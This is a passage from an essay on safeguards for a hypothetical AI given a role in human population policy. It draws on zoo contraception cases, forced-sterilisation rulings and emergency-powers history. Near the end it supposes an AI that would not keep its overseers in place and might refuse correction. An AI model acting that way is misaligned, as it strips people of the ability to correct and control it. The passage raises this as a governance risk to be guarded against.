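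Criminal law has been weaker still. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes enforced sterilisation a crime, but Santana Sánchez notes that no one has been prosecuted for it there. The court can try only human beings, and its definition of the crime excludes birth control that is not permanent in practice. An AI's operators could therefore impose implants on everyone without committing this crime, as long as the implants were reversible in practice. The Inter-American Court also counts forced contraception as a form of reproductive violence, but its judgments bind only the states that accept its jurisdiction.

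These rules can restrain the people who develop an AI or hand power to it. Once an AI governed without human agents, there would be nobody to prosecute, and states could no longer enforce their treaties.

### Safeguards in an agreement with an AI

If people ever gave an AI a role in population policy, they could try to set limits on that role beforehand. The table lists six possible safeguards and compares each with what zoos and sanctuaries have done.

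| Safeguard | Evidence from zoos and sanctuaries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent.** Anyone may refuse contraception and keep the same income, home and medical care. | Animals can't consent, and keepers can only infer what they want. | The Cairo programme and the judgment against Peru |
| **Human-held decisions.** Elected people set any policy, and it lapses unless they renew it. | Zoo staff decide, and the animals have no representative. | Rost's conditions for limited AI authority; applying them to births is an inference |
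| **Alternatives first.** The AI gives up its own land and tries voluntary measures before anyone considers a limit. | Magdeburg killed its cubs without looking for homes. Copenhagen turned down a place for Marius. | Inference from the zoo cases |
| **Disclosure.** The AI publishes its forecasts, its land use and every measure that affects births. | EAZA asks zoos to be open about culling but does not make them publish numbers. | Inference, in line with Rost's demand for transparency |
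| **No killing.** Nobody dies, or goes without medical care, to make room. | Accredited sanctuaries may not kill for space, but many zoos may. | Sanctuary rules for animals; extending them to medical care is an inference |
| **Reversibility.** Any method wears off, and independent doctors can remove it at once. | Most of Nuremberg's treated female baboons became permanently infertile. | Inference from the treatment records |

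Consent needs the most careful wording because a signature is not enough. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Inter-American Court Finds Peru Guilty of Forced Sterilization* (2026) describes a state's duty to secure consent that is free, prior, full and informed, a duty that is especially strict for sterilisation. The Center represented the Ramos family, so it has an interest in a broad reading. Verfassungsblog's *Forced Sterilizations on Trial* (2025) reports that a central question at the hearing was how to assess Celia Ramos's consent when the whole programme put women under pressure. An American case, *Relf v. Weinberger*, raised the same problem in 1974, when a federal judge found that some poor people had agreed to sterilisation under the threat of losing welfare benefits. An AI that paid everyone's income would put the whole population in that position. The safeguard therefore protects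 income, housing and medical care as well as the right to say no.

Requiring consent can also conflict with keeping decisions in human hands. If an elected assembly voted for a two-child limit, a couple who wanted a third child would not have agreed to it. Under the Cairo programme the choice belongs to the couple, so the assembly could inform and persuade people but not forbid births. If a shortage were so extreme that more births would cause living children to starve, many people would want an exception. It would be safer to let only the assembly declare such an emergency, and only for a fixed period. Rost describes how Rome gave its dictators full powers for at most six months, and how modern emergency powers have tended to last longer than intended.

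The rule about alternatives depends on who judges whether any remain. Nuremberg Zoo searched for alternatives for years, but its own staff decided when to stop. An AI that proposed limiting human reproduction would also know the most about the alternatives. Independent experts would have to be able to look for others, perhaps with the help of a rival AI system.

Reversibility is the one safeguard that people could test fully beforehand, by giving a method to volunteers and waiting to see whether they could have children afterwards. The wait matters because fertility can return slowly, as it did in lionesses given deslorelin. Even a perfectly reversible drug would not restore the fertile years lost by a woman who was on it from age 38 to 45.

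The six safeguards would work only if the AI kept the agreement or could not break it. *The Veto Variable* points out that an AI whose goal is human welfare would have no built-in reason to leave its overseers in place, since they are only a few of the people whose welfare it counts. Rost also doubts that anyone can yet guarantee that a much more capable system will accept correction. People would therefore do better to keep control of some things from the start, such as the clinics that remove implants, the laboratories that test food and medicine, and the registers of births.
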